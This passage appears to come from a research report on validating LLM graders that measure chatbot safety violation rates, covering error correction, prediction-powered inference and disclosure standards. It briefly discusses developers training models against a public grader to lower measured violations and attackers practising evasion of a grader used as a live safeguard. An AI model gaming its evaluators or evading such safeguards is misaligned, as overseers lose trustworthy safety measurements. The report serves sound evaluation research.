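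They present their thresholds as starting points that still need testing, and the 5% rule shows why. If only 2% of the sentinel cases were unsafe, a previously perfect grader could stop flagging violations altogether without setting off the alert, because its accuracy would fall only from 100% to 98%. A safety team would need a sentinel set with many violations and should track sensitivity separately from accuracy.

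### Graders that have had some clinical validation

The best-documented case is the grader for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria, and that GPT-4.1 is used to mark whether each response meets each criterion. To check the grader, OpenAI compared its marks with physicians' and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, repeated the comparison on a sample of the same data and got 0.707.

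A score of 0.709 is higher than physicians' own score on the same task. Two to five physicians labeled each item, and *MeditronFO* (2026) got 0.672 by scoring each physician against the others. It also tested another grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698. This doesn't mean that Gemma judges health advice better than a physician does, because a grader that always gave the majority view would outscore most individual physicians on this measure, even where the majority was wrong.

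Two graders with similar validation scores are not necessarily interchangeable. In *MeditronFO*'s own grading, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported on one part of HealthBench, and higher on the full benchmark. The paper attributes the difference to the grader. Because the direction of the difference changed with the type of criterion, no single correction would remove it, and the paper does not compare its results with published HealthBench scores.

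The physicians' check also covered only part of the grader's work. They labeled responses on 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations, but most of the grading uses criteria written for a single conversation. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, these made up 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria, or 85%. GPT-4.1 may do just as well on them, since a specific criterion is often easier to apply than a general one, but the 0.709 isn't enough to show that. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* argues that decisions based on a grader are valid only if it agrees with experts under the conditions of intended use. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* limits its claim in this way. It reports that a grader of answers to surgical patients' questions closely matched physicians on that task, and disclaims any formal equivalence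 with them.

HealthBench wasn't built to measure violations of a safety policy. Keeman and Keeman later trained a grader, aipsy-judge, that is closer to that purpose but less well validated. They report that it catches 92% of crises, but this figure measures agreement with a blend of three commercial graders' verdicts, weighted by how much the psychologist's ratings suggested trusting each grader. The figure also covers all 3,000 turns in the study, which appear to include most of those aipsy-judge trained on. Keeman and Keeman call their results directional rather than validated, and say that a study with several human raters is under way.

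Even one psychologist's labels exposed a dangerous error. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the chatbot's handling of a crisis an average of 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did, on a scale from 0 to 5, across roughly 11 turns. It gave full marks to a response that offered warmth but no urgent help to a user at immediate risk of self-harm.

Most medical studies check their graders less thoroughly than OpenAI checked HealthBench's. Chenyu Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found that 13 had no human experts check the grader, while the other 36 used a median of three experts. Of all 49 studies, 36 did not test for bias, and none tested whether the grader stayed consistent over time. In the larger review of 134 studies, Lingyao Li and colleagues could compare graders' agreement with experts in only 13, where it ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one case they cite, a grader's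 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59 because one rating dominated.

Some researchers now plan how they will validate a grader before they have any results to defend. *EvidenceAgentBench* specifies in advance the sample and analysis for a study in which physicians will grade the same 52 answers as the model graders, without seeing the graders' scores.

### When experts disagree about what is harmful

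Validating a grader assumes that someone can supply correct labels. A skeptic could object that experts disagree about harm, so validation only measures how well the grader agrees with whichever experts happened to take part.

The two clinicians in Afrasyab's study are not the only ones who disagree. Chenyu Li and colleagues report that physicians' macro-F1 against each other on HealthBench ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. On MedHELM, another medical benchmark, clinicians had an intraclass correlation of 0.43 with each other, slightly below the 0.47 for a panel of model graders. A grader's apparent accuracy can also depend heavily on the choice of reference. In one study that Lingyao Li and colleagues cite, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time. Agreement with at least one expert is a lenient standard because when experts split on a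 yes-or-no question, either answer agrees with somebody.

Some disagreements between experts are easier to resolve than others. Keeman and Keeman's psychologist tended to consider medication advice safe unless it named a specific dose. A stricter colleague would label the same responses differently without either making a mistake. The developer can settle that kind of dispute in the written policy. Other disputes concern facts, such as whether a set of instructions would work, and these need more expertise or more evidence.

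Where reference labels still differ, an evaluator can keep several instead of forcing them into one. The HealthBench check compares the grader with every physician's label, and the physicians' agreement with each other shows how much agreement to reasonably expect from the grader. *ClinConsensus* had two separate groups of physicians grade the same outputs, one mostly doctors still in training and the other mostly senior doctors. This lets a researcher see whether a grader's accuracy depends on which group's standard it has to meet.

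A second option is adjudication, in which experts label each response independently, then discuss their disagreements. Chenyu Li and colleagues prefer this to a simple majority vote. Discussion can correct oversights, but a senior or confident member can also persuade the others even when wrong, so the evaluator should keep the original labels. Panels need fuller reporting than a single test result. *The LEADING guideline*, a standard for studies where experts use several sources to reach a best-estimate diagnosis, argues that STARD and similar checklists don't fully cover this kind of assessment.

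If discussion doesn't resolve a case, the evaluator can report it as indeterminate. Bossuyt and colleagues ask authors to explain how they handled indeterminate results from both the test and the reference standard, because the choice can change the accuracy figures considerably. Suppose three experts label 1,000 responses and agree that 15 are unsafe and 945 are safe, but can't agree on the other 40. The grader flags 14 of the 15, 19 of the 945 and 20 of the 40.

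| Treatment of the 40 disputed responses | Violation rate by the experts' labels | Grader's sensitivity | Grader's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as unsafe | 5.5% | 62% | 98% |
| Count them as safe | 1.5% | 93% | 96% |
| Leave them out | 1.6% | 93% | 98% |

Leaving out the disputed responses makes the grader look best, so an evaluator who does this should report how many there were and how many the grader flagged. Readers can then see that the grader is accurate on the clear cases and flags half of the disputed ones. They can also see that the experts' labels are consistent with a violation rate anywhere from 1.5% to 5.5%, and that a more accurate grader wouldn't narrow that range.

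## How far can grader error distort a safety rate, and can it be corrected?

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can calculate how far its mistakes shift a violation rate. The responses a grader flags are a mixture of unsafe ones it caught and safe ones it flagged by mistake. If *p* is the true violation rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the grader will on average flag this share of responses:

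$$q = Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

Solving for *p* turns the observed rate back into the true one:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses at the same rate. When *J* is 0, the verdicts contain no information about which responses are safe, so no formula can correct the measured rate.

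Suppose a grader flags 200 of 10,000 responses, an observed rate of 2%. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the corrected rate is about 1.3%, or about 127 unsafe responses. The grader flagged about 101 of these, and the other 99 flags were false alarms. If the specificity is 0.98 instead, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce all 200 flags.

### Why low rates depend on specificity

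This table gives the corrected rate for the same observed 2% with different graders.

| | Specificity 98% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.5% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 60% | 0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Sensitivity 80% | 0% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Sensitivity 100% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The corrected unsafe rate depends more on the grader's specificity than on its sensitivity, because nearly all the responses are safe and even a tiny false alarm rate produces many false flags. At a specificity of 99%, raising the sensitivity by 40 percentage points lowers the corrected rate from 1.7% to 1.0%. At a sensitivity of 80%, raising the specificity by two points increases it from zero to 2.5%. The grader in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* has a specificity of about 87%, so it would flag about 13% of a perfectly safe model's responses.

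The direction of the error depends on the true rate of unsafe responses. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 overstates any rate below about 4.8% and understates any rate above it. If a model gives unsafe responses to 1% of plain requests and 20% of jailbreaks, the measured rates will be about 1.8% and 16.8%, which makes the jailbreaks look less effective than they are.

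### How certain is the corrected rate?

The evaluator has only estimates of the grader's error rates, from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the interval. With *n* graded responses, and with *m*<sub>s</sub> safe and *m*<sub>u</sub> unsafe responses that people have labeled, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_s} + p^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_u}\right]$$

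Suppose the evaluator estimated the specificity of 0.99 from 500 safe responses and the sensitivity of 0.80 from 50 unsafe ones. The interval Lee and colleagues recommend, which adjusts for small samples, then runs from 0% to 2.3%. A developer who ignored the grader's errors would report 2%, with an interval of 1.7% to 2.3%.

Almost 90% of the variance in this example comes from the specificity term. Grading a million responses instead of 10,000 would therefore barely narrow the interval, but labeling 5,000 safe responses instead of 500 would narrow it to between 0.8% and 1.8%. By Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb, the evaluator should label about 11 safe responses for every unsafe one. Safe responses are also much easier to find.

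Developers often want to show that a rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. It first calculates what share of responses the grader would flag if the true rate were exactly at the limit, which is 2.58% for the grader in the example and a limit of 2%. The test then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in the sample and in both error rates, chosen so that a model at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. With the same labels as before, the cutoff is 1.8%. The grader flagged 2.0%, so the model fails, even though the best estimate of its true rate is 1.3%. It would pass with a limit of 3%, where the cutoff is about 2.6%.

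With a limit of 0.1%, like the one for AILuminate's top grade, the cutoff would be about 0.3%. But this grader would flag about 1% of even a perfect model's responses, so the model would almost certainly fail. The developer would need a grader with fewer false alarms.

Feng and colleagues tried their test in simulations and on real data, including a chatbot's responses to prompts from a safety dataset. The test rarely passed models over the limit. With a good grader, it passed more of the acceptable models than a test using only the human labels, but with a poor grader it passed fewer. A version given the grader's exact error rates did better than any practical method, and Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap".

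They claim in their abstract to control false passes in finite samples, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the number of labels grows. They acknowledge that the approximation may be less accurate when failures are rare, as in many safety tests. Their main simulation used a limit of 25%.

### When the error rates don't carry over

Correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the test as it did in validation. Suppose an old and a new model both have a true violation rate of 4%, and the grader's specificity is 0.995 for both. The new model's violations are harder to spot, so the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.90 for the old model to 0.70 for the new one.

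| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| Observed rate | 4.08% | 3.28% |
| Corrected with the old model's error rates | 4.00% | 3.11% |

The observed rate falls by a fifth although nothing has improved. With 10,000 responses from each model, an ordinary significance test would treat the fall as real (*p* ≈ 0.003). Correcting both rates with the old sensitivity makes the false improvement slightly larger. In general, error rates from an old model put the new model's corrected rate off by

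$$\frac{(Se_{\text{new}}-Se_{\text{old}})\,p + (Sp_{\text{old}}-Sp_{\text{new}})(1-p)}{Se_{\text{old}}+Sp_{\text{old}}-1}$$

The denominator is again *J*, which is small for a poor grader, so a poor grader magnifies any mismatch. On the balanced sample in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders' average accuracy was at most 57%, which implies an average *J* of at most 0.14. Dividing by 0.14 multiplies the mismatch by about seven.

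Grader error can reverse the ranking of two models, and correcting for it can make the result worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimated difference close to zero, but the interval was more than 100 points wide.

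The grader was poor at this task, with a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so a decent safety grader should distort the results less. But correction also failed on mathematics questions, where *J* was higher and Fiedler found no clear difference in the grader's error rates between the two models. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.3 points higher than Qwen's, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. An evaluator who finds no difference in error rates may have too few labels to detect one.

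A safety evaluator would need people to label about 60 violations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the grader's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70. If 4% of responses are violations, the labelers would have to read about 1,500 randomly chosen responses per model to find that many.

Error rates can also differ within a single test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated responses into five languages and checked whether each grader gave the same verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts, alpha across languages was 0.80 for violence and other obvious harms but only 0.46 for advice and automated decisions. Alpha measures consistency rather than accuracy, but a grader that changes its verdict between languages must be wrong in at least one of them. An evaluator who measured the grader's error rates on English prompts about violence would have little reason to assume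 they hold for financial advice in Hindi.

One remedy is to estimate separate error rates for different kinds of response, which the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) can do. Each kind of response then needs its own labels, including enough violations to estimate sensitivity.

### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can also correct a violation rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For a violation rate, it works like this:

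1. The grader scores 10,000 responses and flags 200, or 2.0%.
2. People label another 1,000 responses, drawn at random from the same test, and find 13 unsafe, or 1.3%.
3. The grader scores those 1,000 too. It catches 10 of the 13 violations and wrongly flags 11 safe responses, so it flags 21 in total, or 2.1%.
4. On the labeled responses, the grader's rate was therefore 0.8 points too high. Subtracting this from 2.0% gives an estimate of 1.2%.

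The method makes no assumptions about the grader's accuracy. If the grader's verdicts differ a lot from the human labels, the interval is wide, and it can be wider than the interval from the human labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight, *λ*, for how much to rely on the grader:

$$\hat{p} = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,(\text{grader's rate on the large set} - \text{grader's rate on the labeled set})$$

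With *λ* = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with *λ* = 1 it equals the original method's estimate. PPI++ uses the value that makes the interval narrowest, which is about 0.43 here.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.3% | 0.6% to 2.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.2% | 0.2% to 2.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.2% | 0.4% to 2.0% |
| PPI++ | 1.3% | 0.7% to 1.8% |

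These intervals are rough because they rest on only 13 violations. In this comparison, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than using the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the grader's error rates and disregards that 1.3% of them were violations. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in general chat. None of the seven graders they tested on the Chatbot Arena benchmark was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

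Unlike prediction-powered inference, the Rogan–Gladen correction allows the labeled set to have a different violation rate from the test set. Suppose an evaluator validates the grader on a set in which half the responses are unsafe. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the grader flags 40.5% of that set, 9.5 points below the true rate. Prediction-powered inference would add those 9.5 points to the observed 2% and report 11.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 1.3%, as long as the grader's error rates were the same in both sets.

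Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of labels from each model's own test, or weights that correct for uneven sampling. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions have to be independent of the data used for the correction. If the developer tuned the grader's prompt on the same 1,000 labeled responses, the correction will be wrong.

Fiedler found that PPI++ with separate labels for each model was the most dependable of the methods tested for comparing models. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead but still overestimated the lead, at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points missed the true value.

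### How many human labels a grader can save

PPI++ narrowed the interval in the example only modestly, and no cleverer formula would do much better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when people label a random sample, no unbiased method can beat it. At best, the grader multiplies the value of each human label by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

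Here *ρ* is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's labels. In the example, *ρ*² is about 0.36, so 1,000 human labels plus any number of model verdicts are worth at most about 1,560 human labels.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that this factor can't exceed two if the grader makes mistakes at least as often as the target model fails. They were mainly thinking of new models that answer questions better than their graders do, but they also list safety benchmarks among the cases their proof covers. In a safety test, the condition is that the grader's error rate is at least as high as the violation rate. The grader in the example agrees with people 98.6% of the time but still meets this condition, because it makes 14 mistakes per 1,000 responses and only 13 of those responses are violations.

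Graders save fewer human labels as models become safer. On a jailbreak test where 30% of responses are unsafe, a grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity could reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 4.6. If only 2% of responses are unsafe, the same grader could reduce it by a factor of at most 1.3, and at 0.5%, by at most 1.1. An extension of Dorner and colleagues' result implies that a tenfold reduction when 1% of responses are unsafe would require a grader that is wrong on no more than 0.2% of responses.

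In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with question answering and chat, using a grader could usually reduce the number of human labels needed by well under a factor of two. The reduction exceeded a factor of two when strong models graded a much weaker one. Letting the grader express uncertainty instead of answering yes or no helped somewhat. The proof assumes that the responses people label are chosen at random, so an evaluator may do better by sampling different kinds of response at different rates. However, the experiments showed that this rarely raised the reduction above a factor of two either.

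### Right order, wrong level

Many evaluators would settle for knowing which model is safer. If a grader has the same error rates for models A and B, the observed gap between them is

$$q_A - q_B = (Se+Sp-1)(p_A - p_B)$$

Any grader better than chance will then put the two models in the right order, given enough responses, but it will understate the gap between them. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, true rates of 1% and 2% become observed rates of 2.8% and 3.6%, so the second model's rate appears 28% higher than the first's when it is actually double.

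Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found much larger errors of level in a study of workplace tasks. People with experience in each occupation rated AI responses from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant usable without edits. Lyu and Thompson compared 4,501 of these ratings with those of 33 grader configurations, built from seven models with different prompts and training.

All 33 graders ranked responses to the same task better than chance, but they accepted anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9% of the responses, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Claude Opus 4.7, which accepted the fewest, agreed with the workers on which of two responses was better about 60% of the time. So did a fine-tuned grader that accepted about 90%.

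A grader can match the workers' average score and still produce the wrong acceptance rate. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points above the workers', but it accepted 78.4% of the responses because so many of its scores fell near the cutoff.

The study didn't cover safety. Only one worker rated each response, so some of the disagreement over individual responses comes from the workers' own inconsistency. But that inconsistency can't easily explain why graders reading the same responses had such different acceptance rates.

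When Lyu and Thompson chose a grader by how well it ranked one half of the tasks, its acceptance rate on the other half was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. When they instead chose the grader with the most accurate acceptance rate, the error fell to 5.8 points. Calibrating the acceptance rate directly with the workers' labels cut the error to 0.1 points or less, but a constant fitted to the same labels did about as well without using the grader's scores.

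## What should be disclosed, and what may be withheld?

Readers can correct a violation rate for the grader's mistakes only if the evaluator publishes the grader's error rates or the human labels behind them. Several groups have proposed lists of what evaluators should disclose about their graders. The lists overlap on basics such as the grader's version and instructions, but none of the four compared here includes the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

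### What four proposals ask for

Four voluntary guides address disclosure. The most detailed is *LLJ Cards* (September 2026), in which Chehbouni and colleagues group 45 questions into five cards covering the context, the criteria, the grader's development, the final setup and the evidence that it works. *Evaluation Cards* draws on a review of 52 papers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its guide for outside testers in July 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's guide, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is part of a series by members of the same network.

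| Item | *LLJ Cards* | *Evaluation Cards* | International network | Canadian guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's model and version | Yes, with its size and the date of access | Yes | In the evaluator's records | Yes |
| Grader's instructions | Every final prompt | Yes, and how the evaluator built the rubric | In the evaluator's records | Yes |
| Unreadable verdicts | Only how outputs become scores | Yes | No | No |
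| Check on the verdicts | Yes, by a method the evaluator chooses | Yes, against independent checks | Yes, against people on a representative sample | How far people audited them |
| Sensitivity and specificity | No | No | No | No |
| Kinship between grader and target model | No | No | No | No |
| What to withhold | No | Asks evaluators to explain any secrecy | Only test questions and answers | Yes, in detail |

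A developer could answer all 45 questions without giving either error rate. Chehbouni and colleagues ask how the developer tested the grader's validity and mention correlation with human judgments as a popular method, though correlation can't reveal that a grader is consistently lenient. The network recommends checking the grader for bias and calibration, and suggests prediction-powered inference. An evaluator who followed this advice would usually have the labels needed to estimate both error rates and would only have to publish the estimates.

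The Canadian guide recommends confidence intervals for almost all results, but these usually don't account for the grader's mistakes, so readers would still need its error rates.

The guide also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. The same reasoning supports disclosing the grader, because an outside tester with no ties to a developer could use that developer's model as the grader and have no conflict of interest to declare.

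On *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues ask which models, prompts and settings the developer tried before choosing the final ones, and what results each gave. Without this information, a developer who tried all 12 of Zhang's sets of instructions and kept the most lenient could publish the full final prompt and still mislead readers.

The network's guide mainly covers capability tests. It excludes red-teaming, including automated tests of refusals, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It therefore doesn't cover jailbreak benchmarks or alignment audits, although much of its advice would suit them. The Canadian guide has no such limit. Its example of grader error is a safety test in which a model counts refusals and makes mistakes that skew the result in one direction.

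*Evaluation Cards* is also a working database, and its records show that practice is far from these proposals. Of 50,461 results, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the target model's temperature. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders reported, developers gave none of these settings and outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of them.

These figures describe the target model's settings. The database is less suited to finding gaps in information about graders. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs it, works on the principle that "gaps are data", but the database can show a gap only where it has a field to leave empty. Although its detailed view can show a grader's configuration, the published lists of the fields it collects include none specifically for the grader. The grader also isn't among the seven kinds of setup information the coalition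 asks developers to disclose.

### Rules and official commitments

The EU AI Act places binding obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance by other means, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

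The international network notes that the Code requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result should be right for the test itself, hold in real use, and be the same when someone repeats the test. Companies that sign the Code must also use methods that bring out a model's full abilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

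Another provision requires independent external evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, for a model "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator.

These provisions cover evaluation methods in general and don't single out graders. A regulator could reasonably decide that a result from an unvalidated grader lacks internal validity, or that nobody can reproduce a result from an unnamed one. But that would be an interpretation of the general requirements, and companies might dispute it.

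Naming and checking graders is practical for teams preparing evidence under the Code. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) names its two graders, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compares both with two human raters on a random sample. The graders agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The paper also discloses that Claude refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, which lowered its agreement with the raters.

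In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices, from choosing benchmarks to reporting results. Because the guidance is voluntary, it can't oblige anyone to name or validate a grader.

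Six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

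An auditor could ask which model graded a test and have people relabel a sample of the responses. But the commitments in these reports concern audits in general and don't mention graders. That could change, because the White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### The case for withholding, and what developers can still publish

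If a benchmark's maintainers publish the grading model and its full prompt, a developer can run the same grader during training and reward the responses it passes. This would lower the measured violation rate more than the true one, which is why MLCommons keeps its rule for combining verdicts confidential.

Withholding a grader's prompt so that developers can't train against it makes sense for a benchmark that many developers use, but the argument is weak for a developer's own test, because that developer already has the prompt. Readers of a report on an in-house test need to know whether the grader, or a closely related model, helped train the target model.

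The maintainers of a shared benchmark can publish the grader's model family, version and error rates, along with a summary of the rubric, while keeping the exact prompt secret. They can also keep a second grader private. Suppose both graders flagged 6% of the responses from a developer's old model, but on the new model the public grader flags 2% and the private one 5%. The developer may have trained towards the public grader, or the new model may commit violations that the public grader misses. In either case, people should label a sample of the new model's responses.

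Secrecy is also more reasonable if the grader doubles as a safeguard in a live product, because disclosure could let attackers practise evading it on a copy. A developer could withhold such a grader's exact version from the public and still publish its overall error rates.

Some rubrics are themselves hazardous. To judge whether instructions for making a weapon would work, a grader may need a list of the correct steps, which would be dangerous to publish. A rubric on abuse may contain examples that nobody should circulate. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that detailed reports on biological tests could increase the risks the tests are meant to measure.

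This justifies withholding the hazardous parts of a rubric, but a grader's name, version and overall error rates contain no information about how to make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues let developers remove sensitive details from the example grading prompt they publish. The Canadian guide suggests replacing hazardous test data with a description and, where possible, synthetic examples, and developers could treat rubrics the same way. For example, a summary could omit the seven critical steps but state that a response is unsafe if it correctly supplies at least two of them.

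Withholding details of an evaluation is harder to justify when the result is reassuring. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Details of such a test are less likely to help an attacker, and outsiders have more reason to check the result because a faulty grader could have produced it. The same reasoning applies to claims that a model rarely gives unsafe responses.

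A developer may also use an unreleased model as the grader and not want competitors to learn about it. The developer can still give the grader a permanent label, state which released model it descends from, and report whether it has changed since the last evaluation. Outsiders can't rerun the test or measure the grader's error rates, so the developer has more reason to publish those rates.

The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the grader's prompt and weights to support a claim that the grader hasn't changed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. *Evaluation Cards* mentions hashes as a way to commit to an analysis plan without publishing it. An auditor with access to the files could check that the hash still matches, although a match wouldn't show that the grader is accurate.

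Confidentiality can also be temporary. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share a model's vulnerabilities more widely after fixing them, or after a set period such as 12 months. A developer could also publish a grader's full prompt after retiring the grader, unless the prompt is hazardous.

The last objection is that nobody reads long reports. Completing the 45 questions in *LLJ Cards* for 40 evaluations would take 1,800 answers. *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues, reports that earlier checklists were burdensome and that few developers adopted this kind of documentation. The policy staff interviewed for the paper wanted clear takeaways because they had little time, so the database has a plain-language view as well as a technical one.

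A developer can avoid most of the repetition by describing each grader once, in an appendix, and giving each test a short entry. Each entry needs to include the grader's error rates on that test but can leave out most other details.

### Sharing withheld details with reviewers

Some details unsuitable for the public can still go to reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum sorts information into three tiers, for the public, for trusted networks, and for the few parties who need it to reduce a risk. The Canadian guide has similar tiers, with the model's developer as the third audience. Neither assigns information about graders to a tier, but the following division would fit both.

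| Audience | What it could receive about the grader |
|---|---|
| The public | Model family and version, or ancestry if unreleased; settings; rubric summary; error rates; treatment of unreadable verdicts |
| Auditors and government institutes | Full prompt and rubric; the rule for combining verdicts; a sample of responses with human labels |
| The developer and those responsible for fixing a problem | Weights of an unreleased grader; the specific violations that a deployed grader misses |

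Readers also need to know what the reviewer did. McCaslin and colleagues accept outside confirmation of sensitive details, but this shows only that the details exist, not that the grader is accurate. An auditor could also choose a sample of responses, validate the grader on it and publish the error rates.

The auditor's independence matters too. Huo reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science. An auditor should therefore state who paid for the review, what the auditor examined, and what the developer refused to share.

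### An example of a disclosure statement

Suppose the developer in the biscuit tin example tests a new chatbot, Crumb 3, on 2,000 requests for help opening other people's locked belongings. The grader is an unreleased model called Sieve 2. The developer could publish this statement with the result.

| Line | Statement | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Result | Sieve 2, a model grader, marked 110 of 1,990 responses unsafe (5.5%). | Whether people or a model produced the figure, and the counts behind it |
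| 2. Grader | Sieve 2 is an unreleased model that we fine-tuned from Crumb 2. We have not changed it since 14 August 2026. | Whether two results come from the same grader |
| 3. Settings | Temperature 0, one verdict per response. A second run changed six verdicts and gave 112 unsafe responses. | Whether random variation could explain a difference between models |
| 4. Kinship | Crumb 2 is Crumb 3's predecessor. We did not use Sieve 2 to train Crumb 3. Referee 4, another company's model, flagged 6.6% of the same responses. On an unrelated chatbot's responses, Sieve 2 flagged 9.0% and Referee 4 flagged 10.1%. | Whether Sieve 2 is more lenient with its relative than with other models (the gap is 1.1 points both times) |
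| 5. Rubric | A response is unsafe if it gives a working way to open the lock, even after a refusal or as advice about the user's own property. | Whether the paperclip tip counts as a violation |
| 6. Unreadable verdicts | We left out 10 responses. Counting them as unsafe would give 6.0%. | Whether the treatment of unreadable verdicts could change the conclusion |
| 7. Human check | Two trained people labeled the 110 flagged responses and 400 random others, without seeing the verdicts or the chatbot's name. They found 80 and 4 unsafe. They disagreed on 17 responses, which a third person decided. | Whether the labels are independent, and how often people disagree |
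| 8. Error rates | Sensitivity is about 81% (95% interval 63% to 94%) and specificity about 98%. The corrected violation rate is 5.0% (roughly 3.7% to 6.2%). | How many violations the grader missed, and whether the true rate could exceed a limit |
| 9. Earlier results | Our last report gave Crumb 2 a rate of 7.4%, using Sieve 1. Sieve 2 gives the same stored responses a rate of 5.7%. | Whether the chatbot improved or the grader became more lenient |
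| 10. Withheld details | We withheld the weights and the full prompt, which describes ways to open locks. An auditor, whom we paid, read the prompt and relabeled 100 of the 510 responses, agreeing with us on 96. | Whether anyone outside the company examined the withheld prompt, and who paid for the review |

Readers can reproduce the corrected rate from the seventh line. Four violations among 400 of the 1,880 responses that the grader passed imply about 19 among all 1,880. Adding the 80 that it caught gives about 99 violations in 1,990 responses, or 5.0%.

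The ninth line changes the conclusion most. The published rate fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, but when Sieve 2 grades both chatbots, the rate falls only from 5.7% to 5.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.
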